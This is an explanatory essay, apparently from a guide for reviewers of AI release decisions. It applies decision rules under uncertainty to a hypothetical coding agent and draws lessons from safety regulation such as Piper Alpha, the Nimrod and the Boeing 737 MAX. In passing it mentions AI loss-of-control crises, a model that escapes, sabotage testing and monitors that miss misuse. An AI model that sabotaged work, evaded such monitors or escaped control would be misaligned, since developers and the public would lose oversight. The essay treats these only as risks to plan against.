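Firms can also make their results depend less on what competitors do, for instance by selling a product that differs from everyone else's. Simon thought competition raised a deeper problem, which the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot had identified in the nineteenth century. When a market has only a few sellers, each one's best choice depends on what the others choose, so none can work out its best choice without assuming something about the others. The market for the most capable AI models has this problem. A developer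 with long contracts and a reputation for reliability risks less by letting a rival launch first. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) similarly argues that countries should put resilience and risk management at the core of a competitive AI strategy.

A safety policy can make a developer's decisions depend more on what its rivals do. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes a provision in Anthropic's proposals that lets a developer lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. If a company relies on such a provision, the reviewer should find out who decided that the rival had passed the threshold, and on what evidence.

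Simon recommended widening the range of options whenever the known ones are very risky. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release and limits on access as options. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer can add safeguards, halt the deployment or recall a model it has already released.

Simon did not work out when people should prefer one kind of action to another, so a reviewer should not expect equal effort on all four. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so most buffers are useless in that case and gathering information before the release matters much more.

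### Why a bare choice is a warning sign

If the minutes show that the deciders considered only releasing the model or not releasing it, the reviewer should be suspicious. Abandoning a finished model is expensive, and without an intermediate option, anyone who wants some of the model's benefits has to argue for accepting all of its risk.

People often choose from a "consideration set", the options they actually look at, rather than from the full range. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) would not necessarily fault people who leave options out because evaluating everything is too much work. They are more critical of people who disregard an option they could have recognised and evaluated without effort. Every large AI developer knows about staged release, so a board that never discussed it would struggle to explain why.

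Sometimes a choice seems binary, but there may be other options. A developer cannot publish half of a model's weights, for example, but it could host the model instead or publish the weights of a weaker one.

### One release scored in three scenarios

Suppose a developer has built a coding agent that could also help criminals break into computer systems. The developer could release it to everyone, start with vetted customers and expand in stages, spend three months improving the safeguards before releasing it to everyone, or withhold it. The table gives invented scores for each option in three scenarios. The scores are benefits minus harms to everyone affected, including strangers.

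| Option | Safeguards hold | Detectable misuse | Severe undetected misuse | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | −20 | −500 | −500 |
| Staged release | 70 | 40 | −60 | −60 |
| Delay, then release | 60 | 30 | −200 | −200 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staged release does better than delay in every scenario, which makes delay what decision theorists call a "dominated" option. Dominitz and Manski report that there is essentially a consensus against choosing dominated options. Choosing among the remaining options is harder.

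Delay scores badly here because the developer would release the agent after the three months whatever happened. If the developer used the time to run a test that reliably revealed severe misuse, it could withhold the agent in that scenario, and the scores for delay would become 60, 30 and 0. So when a company proposes a delay, the reviewer should ask what the company expects to learn and which finding would stop the release.

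### Worst-case choice

The most cautious rule is worst-case choice, also called maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied. The deciders find each option's worst result and choose the option whose worst result is least bad. If w(c, s) is the score of option c in scenario s, they choose the c whose minimum score across all scenarios is largest. In the table, that option is withholding, which never scores below 0.

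The rule ranks options only by their worst results. If staged release gained 7,000 instead of 70 when the safeguards held, the deciders would still withhold the agent. As long as withholding scores 0 in every case, they would never release anything that could do net harm. The rule is sensible when the worst case would be ruinous and there is real evidence that it could happen, but applying it to every product would give up many benefits to avoid small losses.

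### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage, another statistician, thought Wald's rule was too pessimistic and suggested minimax regret in 1951. The regret of an option in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best score available in that scenario. The deciders take these steps:

1. Find the best score in each scenario. Here the best scores are 100, 40 and 0.
2. Subtract each option's score from the best score in the same scenario.
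3. Note the largest regret for each option.
4. Choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if safeguards hold | Regret under detectable misuse | Regret under severe misuse | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 60 | 500 | 500 |
| Staged release | 30 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Delay, then release | 40 | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Withhold | 100 | 40 | 0 | 100 |

Staged release has the smallest maximum regret, at 60. Withholding comes second, because it would give up 100 points of benefit if the safeguards turned out to work. (A delay with a perfectly reliable test would do better than either, with a maximum regret of 40.)

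*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse this rule with worst-case choice, although the two agree only in special cases, such as when the best available score is the same in every scenario. A reviewer who reads that a board "minimised the worst outcome" should therefore find out whether it compared losses or regrets.

Minimax regret also treats missing out on 100 points of benefit as equal to causing 100 points of harm. Many people would reject that, especially if they would suffer the harm and someone else would get the benefit. Decision-makers who agree with them could weight harms more heavily in the scores, and should say so if they do.

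### What the deciders would have to believe

The deciders may reject both rules and argue that full release is best on average. If we set aside detectable misuse for now and call the probability of severe misuse p, full release has an expected value of 100(1 − p) − 500p, or 100 − 600p. Staged release has an expected value of 70(1 − p) − 60p, or 70 − 130p. Full release is best only if 470p is less than 30, or p is below about 6.4 per cent. Above that, staged release is best until p reaches about 54 per cent, and then withholding is best.

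The reviewer can use this result without knowing p. They can ask the deciders why they believed the probability was below 6.4 per cent, what evidence they had, and whether specialists outside the company would agree. If nobody at the company can answer, nobody there had good grounds for thinking full release was better on average.

The calculation overstates the case for full release because it leaves out detectable misuse. If detectable misuse has a 20 per cent chance, full release is best only if the chance of severe misuse is below about 2.6 per cent. If the chance of detectable misuse is above one in three, full release cannot be best even if severe misuse is impossible.

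The example also shows how much a missing option can matter. If the company had considered only full release and withholding, full release would have had the higher expected value whenever the probability of severe misuse was below one in six. At a probability of 10 per cent, full release has an expected value of 40 and withholding 0, so the board could have approved full release in good faith, even though staged release would have had an expected value of 57.

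In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) call this running the analysis "backward". Analysts start with a proposed choice and work out what people would have to believe to prefer another. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office expected the guarantee to cost taxpayers money. RAND ran a model on thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing, and almost any other assumption would have reversed their conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee.

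### Satisficing across scenarios

Decision-makers can also satisfice. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes this as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then finding the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

The result depends heavily on the level they set. If a score of 0 is good enough, withholding passes in all three scenarios and no other option does. If they require at least 40, staged release passes in two scenarios, full release and delay in one each, and withholding in none. A company that sets the level after seeing the scores can get almost any answer it likes, so the reviewer should look for a dated record of the level.

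Another version needs a best guess but doesn't require anyone to trust it. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* explains that under the robust satisficing rule, the deciders ask how wrong their best guess could be before an option stopped being satisfactory. Suppose the developer's best guess is a 2 per cent chance of severe misuse, and it wants an expected value of at least 50. (This again leaves out detectable misuse.) At 2 per cent, full release has an expected value of 88 and staged release 67. But full release falls below 50 once the probability passes 8.3 per cent, while staged release stays above 50 until 15.4 per cent. The rule therefore favours staged release, even though its expected value is 21 points lower at the best guess.

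That advantage disappears if the developer insists on an average of at least 65. Full release meets that target at probabilities up to 5.8 per cent, but staged release only up to 3.8 per cent. Demanding targets for benefits can therefore make the riskier option look more robust.

### When a less careful rival fills the gap

Developers often argue that if they hold a model back, someone less careful will release a similar one. Decision-makers can test this argument by adding that release as a fourth scenario.

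| Option | A less careful rival fills the gap | Worst result in all four scenarios | Largest regret in all four scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 80 | −500 | 500 |
| Staged release | 60 | −60 | 60 |
| Delay, then release | −20 | −200 | 200 |
| Withhold | −150 | −150 | 230 |

Withholding is no longer safe, because customers would turn to the rival's more dangerous agent. Staged release is now the best option under the worst-case rule, as it already was under minimax regret. Full release is still the worst option under both rules, so even a strong argument about rivals does not justify releasing the agent to everyone at once.

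Adding one column changed the most cautious answer from withholding to releasing, and any developer could add one. The reviewer should ask whether a rival has a comparable model, whether customers would switch to it, and how the company arrived at −150. If the loss from withholding were 50 instead, withholding would still be the best option under worst-case choice. The reviewer should also ask whether the rival would release its model anyway. If so, much of the harm would happen whatever the developer did, and the scores for full and staged release should include that harm.

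Two developers can also use this argument against each other, since each can regard the other as the less careful rival. If both release for that reason, neither has shown that withholding would have been worse if the other had also withheld. This is Cournot's problem again, and the developers cannot solve it with a table that treats the rival's behaviour as a fact about the world. They might do better by agreeing on common tests, which would make them less dependent on each other.

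### Robust decision making

Three or four scenarios may leave out the combination of conditions that causes the trouble. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making to search for such combinations with a computer. A strategy is robust if it performs well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. The process that Lempert and colleagues describe has four steps:

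1. The people involved in the decision agree on their goals, the options and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts run a model on hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and record how each option performs.
3. They search the results for the conditions that distinguish failures from successes.
4. The deciders compare the costs and benefits of fixing the weaknesses, often add a new option, and go through the steps again until they settle on a plan.

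A very small version shows how this could work for staged release. Suppose the first stage gains 70 points before counting any misuse. Criminals make 10, 50 or 200 attempts to misuse the agent, the monitor misses 5, 20 or 50 per cent of them, and each missed attempt subtracts 1 or 5 points. The release does more harm than good in four of the 18 combinations, all of which have at least 50 attempts and a monitor that misses at least 20 per cent.

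Suppose the developer could improve the plan with a smaller first stage that would gain only 60 points but would never attract more than 50 attempts. This stage would do net harm in two combinations instead of four. In both, the monitor misses half of the attempts and each missed attempt does 5 points of harm. The developer has given up 10 points and learned that it should check the monitor next, without estimating the probability of any combination.

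A real application is much larger but follows the same pattern. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California, wrote a long-term plan in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases and counted it as a failure when the total cost was at least 20 per cent above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases. Costs were high when rainfall dropped by at least a tenth while less of the rain reached underground reserves and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

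The agency could greatly improve the plan without predicting the climate by comparing supply with demand every five years and acting when the gap grew too wide. With the same initial investments, this cut the number of failures in the model to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan that also recycled more water and stored more from wet years, which reduced the failures to 25. These modeled results do not show how the plan performed in practice. An AI developer could similarly decide in advance which signs of misuse would make it stop expanding access, and check for them on a schedule.

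### Applications to AI policy

Writers on AI policy have begun to recommend planning of this kind. Mengesha proposes stress-testing safety policies across hundreds of futures, arguing that plans based on predictions lead either to gridlock, because people cannot agree on the predictions, or to overconfidence. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls for government rules that would hold up whether progress stalls or speeds up by 2030, because the OECD has found too little evidence to rule out any of its scenarios. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends prioritizing investments that would be valuable in every scenario, since reasonable experts disagree about the substance.

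In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated the abilities governments would need in AI crises such as a loss of control over a model or an AI-assisted cyberattack. They then ranked these abilities under several decision rules, for example by counting only abilities that helped without backfiring, or only those with no substitute. Most rules produced nearly the same ranking, with coordination inside government and between countries close to the top. The exception, a rule that counted only abilities decisive enough to stop the crisis, put shutting down or containing a deployed model first.

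If that pattern holds up, people could often agree on what to do without first agreeing on how cautious to be. The pilot is weak evidence, because it covered only 13 of 65 abilities, with at most two ratings each. But a reviewer could run the same check on a release by applying several rules to the company's own table. In the four-scenario table above, worst-case choice and minimax regret both favour staged release, which is a better argument for it than either rule alone.

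Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies minimax regret to how an AI company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. Nobody knows how well safety research will work, so Gan considers 13 possibilities and looks for a fixed division that would do nearly as well in each as one chosen with full knowledge. In the ten cases where safety research does not also make models more capable, the main version of the chosen rule adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. In the other three, it adds as much as 5.9 points.

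These small regrets do not mean that the risk is small. In one of the 13 cases, where the danger continues after the company stops developing stronger models, the same rule leaves a 99.25 per cent probability of catastrophe. Its regret is low because no other rule Gan tested would have done much better. A company that reports a low maximum regret for a release should therefore also report the harm it expects in each scenario, and it needs a new option if every one on its list is terrible.

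### The choice of scenarios can decide the answer

Critics can fairly object that whoever writes the scenarios controls the result. Dominitz and Manski note that the chosen action can change greatly with the list of possible situations, even if the options, scores and rule stay the same. Adding the rival scenario changed the worst-case choice in this way. The problem is worse if the company counts the scenarios in which each option avoids a loss. Full release avoids a loss in one of the three original scenarios, but if the company split "safeguards hold" into four similar versions, full release would avoid a loss in four out of six.

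Governments have made mistakes of this kind without trying to cheat. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's 15 national planning scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the agency's list of needs. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government did not plan for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19.

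Their remedy is to commit to a few dimensions in advance and then write a scenario for every combination. Three yes-or-no dimensions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, give eight scenarios for each type of threat. For the coding agent, a developer might ask whether the misuse is deliberate, whether the monitor catches it, and whether the damage is reversible. The developer would then have to consider deliberate, undetected and irreversible misuse, even if nobody wanted to discuss it. The choice of dimensions can still be biased, but outsiders can see it and object.

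A list of scenarios can also be too long. Dominitz and Manski criticise both people who are certain without good reason and people who ignore credible evidence and treat nearly everything as possible. If the developer added a scenario in which even a withheld agent escapes and does 10,000 points of damage, worst-case choice would depend entirely on that scenario. The reviewer should expect a reason for each scenario that determines the answer, and should ask people who opposed the release which scenarios they would have added.

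### Regret depends on the list of options

Minimax regret has an odd property that worst-case choice lacks. Adding an option that nobody chooses can reverse the ranking of the other options.

In the three original scenarios, the developer might also have the option of withholding the agent and paying to strengthen the computer defences of hospitals and power companies. This option would score −20 if the safeguards would have held, 0 under detectable misuse, and 50 under severe misuse, because it would protect people from criminals who use other tools. The best available score under severe misuse would then rise from 0 to 50, which would raise the maximum regret of staged release from 60 to 110. Withholding alone would still have a maximum regret of 100, and the new option would have one of 120. The minimax regret choice would therefore switch from staged release to withholding alone, although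 the new option would rank third.

This looks irrational, because nothing about staged release or withholding has changed. A defender of the rule could reply that regret measures missed opportunities, and the company now has a new one. That makes the change understandable, but it doesn't stop a company from adding or removing options until it gets the answer it wants. The reviewer can check for this by repeating the calculation with each option left out in turn, and with any realistic option the company ignored added in. If the answer keeps changing, the company should not present minimax regret as its reason for the decision.

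### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, hold that a rational person can always assign some probability, however uncertain they are. On this view, people who use the other rules are still relying on probabilities without stating them. A board that prefers staged release to full release is acting as if severe misuse were more likely than 6.4 per cent, and should say so. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, take seriously the related worry that robust satisficing may seem plausible only because people implicitly rely on the kind of probabilities that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. Someone impressed that an option works in nine scenarios out of ten may be assuming that the ten are about equally likely.

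The objection is right that a choice implies something about probability, and the 6.4 per cent calculation relies on this, but the implication can be very loose. Staged release has the highest expected value for any probability of severe misuse between 6.4 and 54 per cent, so a board can choose it for that reason without believing any particular number in that range. Dominitz and Manski also object that people often have little credible basis for choosing one set of probabilities over another. If one specialist says 1 per cent and another says 20, an average of 10.5 per cent looks precise but hides the disagreement that the board most needs to know about.

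Thorstad replies that the objection confuses the question of what makes an action right with the question of how to find the right action. Even if the right action is always the one with the highest expected utility, calculating expected utilities may be a poor way to find it. A parent who calculated the expected utility of every kindness to a child would probably be a worse parent than one who acted from love. Thorstad therefore defends robust decision making and similar methods as heuristics for institutions, meaning practical procedures that usually lead to good choices with reasonable effort. He does not claim that they define which choice is right.

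He gives several reasons to expect these methods to work under deep uncertainty. A full probability model that performed as well would be very expensive, and reputable consultants often refuse to build one because they could not make it reliable. When data is scarce, extra detail can also make a model's predictions worse. Many institutions face high stakes and make decisions as groups, which suits these methods better than simple satisficing. The methods also guide the whole process, including how to look for options, build a model and decide when to stop, whereas a rule such as choosing by the worst case applies only at the end.

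This is a good defence of the methods, but it works only if they usually lead to good choices, and nobody can yet check that for AI releases. Thorstad concludes only that institutions should sometimes use them. A reviewer should not mark a company down for using probabilities instead, provided it shows how much its answer depends on them. Suppose a Bayesian board thinks the chance of severe misuse could be anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent, and again leaves out detectable misuse. If 1 per cent is right, full release scores about 25 points more on average than staged release. If 20 per cent is right, it scores 64 points less. The board could still choose full release, but it would have to explain why it gave the lower figure so much more weight.

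## What safety regulators learned from inspecting process

A company's file can show sensible options and a sensible rule for choosing among them even if the company decided before anyone wrote the file. The reviewer's fifth step is to test whether the process could have changed what the company did. Safety regulators have tried to run this kind of test for decades in food plants, chemical works, oil platforms and aircraft factories, with mixed success.

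### Rules that make firms manage their own risks

A regulator can tell firms which equipment or methods to use, or it can set a result they must achieve, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical. Under management-based regulation, it instead requires firms to plan for and manage their risks, without specifying a method or a result.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when it makes sense to regulate how firms manage their risks. Rules about equipment work well when firms are alike and their technology changes slowly, because one rule then suits nearly all of them. Rules about results work well when the regulator can measure those results easily. If firms differ widely and their results are hard to monitor, requiring them to study their own risks may be the best option left, because they know their staff and machinery better than inspectors do.

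That knowledge is useful only if a firm has a reason to look for dangers and act on what it finds. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a study of its processes would show a firm how to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will do the study if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the study would uncover a measure that helps only the public, which the regulator would make the firm adopt at a cost of $2 million. That adds an expected cost of $200,000, so the firm would expect to lose $100,000 and is better off not doing the study.

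An AI developer has an incentive to run weak tests if every sign of sabotage leads to a long delay. Coglianese and Lazer think that regulators will usually have to enforce both the planning and the follow-through. Planning alone can be enough when the firm's interests overlap with the public's. Massachusetts requires plants to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80 per cent of the plants said they had carried out at least some of the projects. An AI developer's interests overlap with the public's on ordinary bugs, which annoy customers, but less on rare harms to strangers. For those harms, a reviewer should check how hard the company searched before checking whether it fixed what it found.

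### From plan to inspection in a food plant

US meat inspectors used to rely on looking at carcasses and smelling them, a method known as "poke and sniff". It cannot detect bacteria, and fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before laboratory results arrive. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) ordered meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called hazard analysis and critical control points. A plant that makes cooked chicken might apply it like this:

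1. Staff draw a flow chart of every stage from delivery to dispatch and list what could go wrong, such as *Salmonella* surviving the oven.
2. They identify the critical control points, where they can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. The oven is one.
3. They set a limit for each point, such as 165°F at the centre of every piece.
4. They decide how often to measure the temperature and how to record it.
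5. They decide what to do if a batch misses the limit. They must keep unsafe food off the market, find the cause and stop it from happening again.
6. They check whether the whole plan is working, and keep records for the inspector.

The inspector can read the plan and the records, watch the production line and take samples. American plants can use a plan without prior approval, although Canada requires approval for fish plants.

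The early inspections went badly. In 2000 and 2001 the USDA reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations at 44. In 42 cases the hazard analysis was incomplete. The USDA had inspectors in every plant it oversaw, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan covered the right hazards. Its two largest inspection offices said they might need another five years to review all the plans. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates seafood, visited each fish processor once a year and looked at one product line. About half the time that line was not running, so the inspector could only read paperwork.

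Food seems to have become safer anyway. *Salmonella* became about 10 to 60 per cent less common, depending on the type of meat, and illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer note that these comparisons do not rule out other causes. If the new system did help, an incomplete plan can be useful as long as it covers the common hazards. That is less reassuring for an AI release, because the hazard missing from the plan could be the catastrophic one. Reviewers would make the same mistake as the meat inspectors if they only checked that a developer followed its own testing plan.

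A firm may also leave a hazard out on purpose. Coglianese and Lazer point out that it gains little by listing a danger that inspectors are unlikely to notice and that would be expensive to fix. The regulator relies on the firm's expertise to find hidden hazards, and the firm can use that expertise to work out which ones it can avoid disclosing.

### Evidence from toxic chemicals

The best evidence on management-based regulation comes from pollution control. In the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring manufacturers to plan how to control toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants that had to plan with plants that did not, using data on just over 31,000 plants across the country. Those that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Bennear's earlier work on the same laws found that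 the plants they covered cut releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants, according to Coglianese and Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*.

The gains may not have lasted. In later summaries of the 2007 study, Coglianese wrote that the reduction was roughly 30 per cent and persisted for about six years after a state adopted its law. A plant probably finds the cheapest improvements when it first studies its processes, and finds less in later rounds of planning.

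Ramirez Harrington (2013), in *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, is more doubtful. The study followed plants owned by large companies from 1991 to 2001. Mandatory planning led them to adopt more pollution prevention practices but did not meaningfully reduce their pollution. Numerical targets reduced pollution, but only at plants that had faced a lot of enforcement. The two studies covered different plants, so both may be right. Large AI companies have more in common with the plants Ramirez Harrington studied, and a reviewer who counted their safety activities could easily overestimate how safe they are.

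Whether anyone can check the results also seems to matter. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found that state prevention programmes of all kinds were associated with average releases about 12 per cent lower. But when a programme made regulators better able to monitor plants, reported releases could rise or fall, depending on whether the regulators could verify the reports. A related paper, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, found that plants responded to filing fees and non-reporting penalties only when the chemicals were easy to monitor.

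The theory behind management-based rules recommends them where results are hard to monitor, but they may also be hardest to enforce there. Bennear and Coglianese, in *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, describe the gains from flexible rules in general as "marginal and at times only potential". There is even less evidence for rare disasters. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* of safety regulation in dangerous industries (2018) concludes that the effect of such rules on catastrophic risk can be hard to discern, and that systematic research on which kinds of rule work is lacking. It suggests that regulators and firms track near misses instead.

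### How safety cases became law offshore

British regulators already required forms of safety case for nuclear sites and large chemical plants, and a disaster in the North Sea led them to extend the idea. On July 6, 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. That night another shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. Gas leaked out and exploded, and the fire then burst the large gas pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to other platforms. The disaster killed 167 people.

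Piper Alpha's permit-to-work system required staff to fill in a form for each maintenance job so that the next shift would know which equipment was out of use. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found that workers and supervisors routinely departed from this procedure. A government inspector visited the platform the month before the disaster and did not uncover the problem. Cullen considered such inspections too superficial to be a useful test of safety.

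Cullen's 1990 report recommended that every offshore operator write a safety case that identified the major hazards, showed that the operator had controlled them, and showed that the crew could shelter and escape if the controls failed. He wanted companies to work out the dangers of their own platforms, which detailed government rules had not made them do. Regulations in 1992 made safety cases a legal requirement and barred operators from running a platform unless the Health and Safety Executive, the UK's workplace safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

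No British offshore platform has had a disaster comparable to Piper Alpha since 1988. This is encouraging but weak evidence that safety cases work, because such disasters were rare before then too.

### The Nimrod safety case

Safety cases later spread to military aircraft, including the Nimrod, a surveillance plane that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air pipe that had been dangerously close to the fuel system for decades.

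BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod only the year before, working with a Ministry of Defence team. *The Nimrod Review*, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report for the government, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that it had become a paperwork exercise. Nearly everyone involved assumed the plane was safe because it had flown successfully for over 30 years. They saw their task as documenting its safety, so they did not look hard for reasons to doubt it.

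BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified", but gave the ministry the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's team then closed the remaining hazards without proper grounds. QinetiQ, a defence technology company that was supposed to give independent advice, endorsed the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. A hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the project was still under way, but nobody used this warning to find the larger danger.

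Three organisations had therefore approved a safety case that missed the hazard most likely to have destroyed the plane. An outsider could learn very little from their approvals, since each organisation relied on work that another had not done properly. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents that focus on the main dangers and are written with the people who operate the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because a team that sets out to write a safety case already knows what it is supposed to conclude.

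A reviewer of an AI release can apply the lesson of the Nimrod by picking the worst hazard on the developer's list and tracing it to the evidence. For RobotCorp's coding agent, that hazard would be sabotage. The reviewer would check who closed the item, when, and what they had read. It also helps to count how many hazards were still open when senior managers approved the release.

### When the maker inspects itself

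A regulator with too few specialists may let a manufacturer's own staff do some of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long done this. When it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing employees approved much of the design on the FAA's behalf.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far the software could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and made it work at low speeds too. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS in two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. An international panel of regulators later found that the FAA had received information about MCAS only in fragments, sent to separate groups, so its staff could not easily see how the changes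 affected the whole plane.

A 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee described how the delegated checks failed. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of these representatives who responded reported signs of undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

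The FAA also had a chance to act between the crashes. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency had this estimate and still let the plane fly while Boeing worked on the software, so better paperwork from Boeing would not have solved the problem.

Coglianese and Lazer warn that outside auditors who depend on the firms they inspect are likely to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors. A reviewer of an AI release should therefore ask who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them, and whether they can report a problem without the developer's permission. The reviewer should also repeat a few of the developer's checks independently, starting with anything new or changed since the first safety analysis. If RobotCorp tested its coding agent when it could only suggest code,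 and then let it install code by itself, the old tests no longer support the decision to deploy it.

### Too much process

Regulators can also require so much process that it does harm. In 2025 the British government asked the economist John Fingleton, a former head of the UK's competition regulator, to lead a review of nuclear regulation. In November his taskforce reported that the UK had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power stations. It blamed overlapping regulators, an aversion to risk, and a system that rewarded following procedures more than getting good results. It made 47 recommendations, including creating a single commission to lead on nuclear decisions.

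In the review's best-known example, measures to protect fish at the Hinkley Point C power station would cost about £700 million and save an estimated 0.083 salmon a year, or one every 12 years. The measures would also save several hundred twaite shad a year, a protected species, so the salmon figure alone makes the case look more absurd than it is. Environmental groups disputed how the review had presented the costs and benefits. Even so, £700 million would buy far more protection for wildlife almost anywhere else.

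Excessive process and paper compliance can both arise when nobody has to ask whether a step could change anything. An official who demands one more study rarely gets blamed for the delay, and a company that supplies the study can show that it complied. At an AI developer, a useless test also takes time that specialists could have spent on a useful one. The reviewer should therefore ask which error each step is meant to catch and recommend dropping any step for which nobody has an answer. A company that removes ten pointless forms and adds one good test for sabotage has improved its process, even though it has less paperwork to show.

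### Why organisations drift into paper compliance

Presumably few of the people who worked on the Nimrod safety case wanted a useless document. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation in their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations*, which argues that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders regard them as proper, not because they help with the work. A hospital, school or company with the expected departments and procedures attracts money, staff and public trust more easily.

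The expected procedures often get in the way of daily work. Organisations deal with this by separating the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They keep the official procedure for outsiders, while employees do the job in whatever way seems practical. Everyone avoids looking too closely at the gap and assumes that colleagues are acting in good faith. Piper Alpha's permit system fits this description well.

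A voluntary programme at the US Environmental Protection Agency may be a milder case. The agency rewarded plants that adopted environmental management systems and promised to go beyond the law. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the agency never managed to show that members had better environmental results than other plants. The only major difference researchers found was that members placed more value on outreach to the public and the government.

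Michael Power, a professor of accounting, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why inspecting an organisation's process often reveals little about how the work is done. Auditors rarely have the time or knowledge to examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then tries to make that system easy to audit, with more forms and signatures and clearer records. An auditor can truthfully report that the controls exist and still know little about whether they work.

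Both theories suggest that paper compliance can arise without anyone acting in bad faith, and that stricter demands for documents can make it worse. They also fit the worry that employees who know what their evaluators want will simply supply it. But neither theory implies that every formal procedure is empty. Pilots, for example, use formal checklists because a missed step can kill them. The risk of paper compliance is greatest when the people who fill in the forms would not suffer from a mistake and would not soon find out about it. Staff who test an AI model for rare catastrophes are often in that position.

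### Signs that a reviewer can check

A sham process produces the same documents as a real one, so the reviewer has to look for traces that only a genuine process would leave. Four signs should make the reviewer suspicious, although each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion predates the analysis | Dates on launch plans, customer contracts and the first draft of the safety case | The launch date was provisional, and the company had moved such dates before |
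| No finding could have stopped the release | Stopping rules that staff wrote before the tests, and earlier releases that the company changed or cancelled | These tests were for later improvements, and other tests could have stopped the release |
| Every deadline held | Planned and actual dates for past reviews and releases | The schedule left plenty of time to fix problems |
| Objections have no recorded answer | Issue trackers, messages and interviews with the people who objected | Somebody answered in person, and the objector confirms it |

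The first sign is the most common, but a launch date in the calendar is weak evidence of it because every company plans launches in advance. The evidence is stronger if the company wrote the first draft of its safety case in favour of release before the main test results arrived, then kept the same argument whatever the results were. The Nimrod team's belief that the plane was "safe anyway" is an extreme example.

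A company's record of meeting deadlines is informative about its reviews only over many releases. Suppose a serious review would find a reason to delay one release in five. A company with serious reviews would still have an 11 per cent chance of ten punctual releases in a row, which is unusual but believable. The chance of 20 in a row is about 1 per cent. Anyone assessing a company with that record should ask what problems, if any, its reviews had found.

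A reviewer can also ask the company for a case in which its process changed a decision. A good answer would name the test, the person who raised the problem and what the company did differently. If managers can describe only delays of a day or two, or changes to the wording of a report, the process probably has little influence on the company's decisions.

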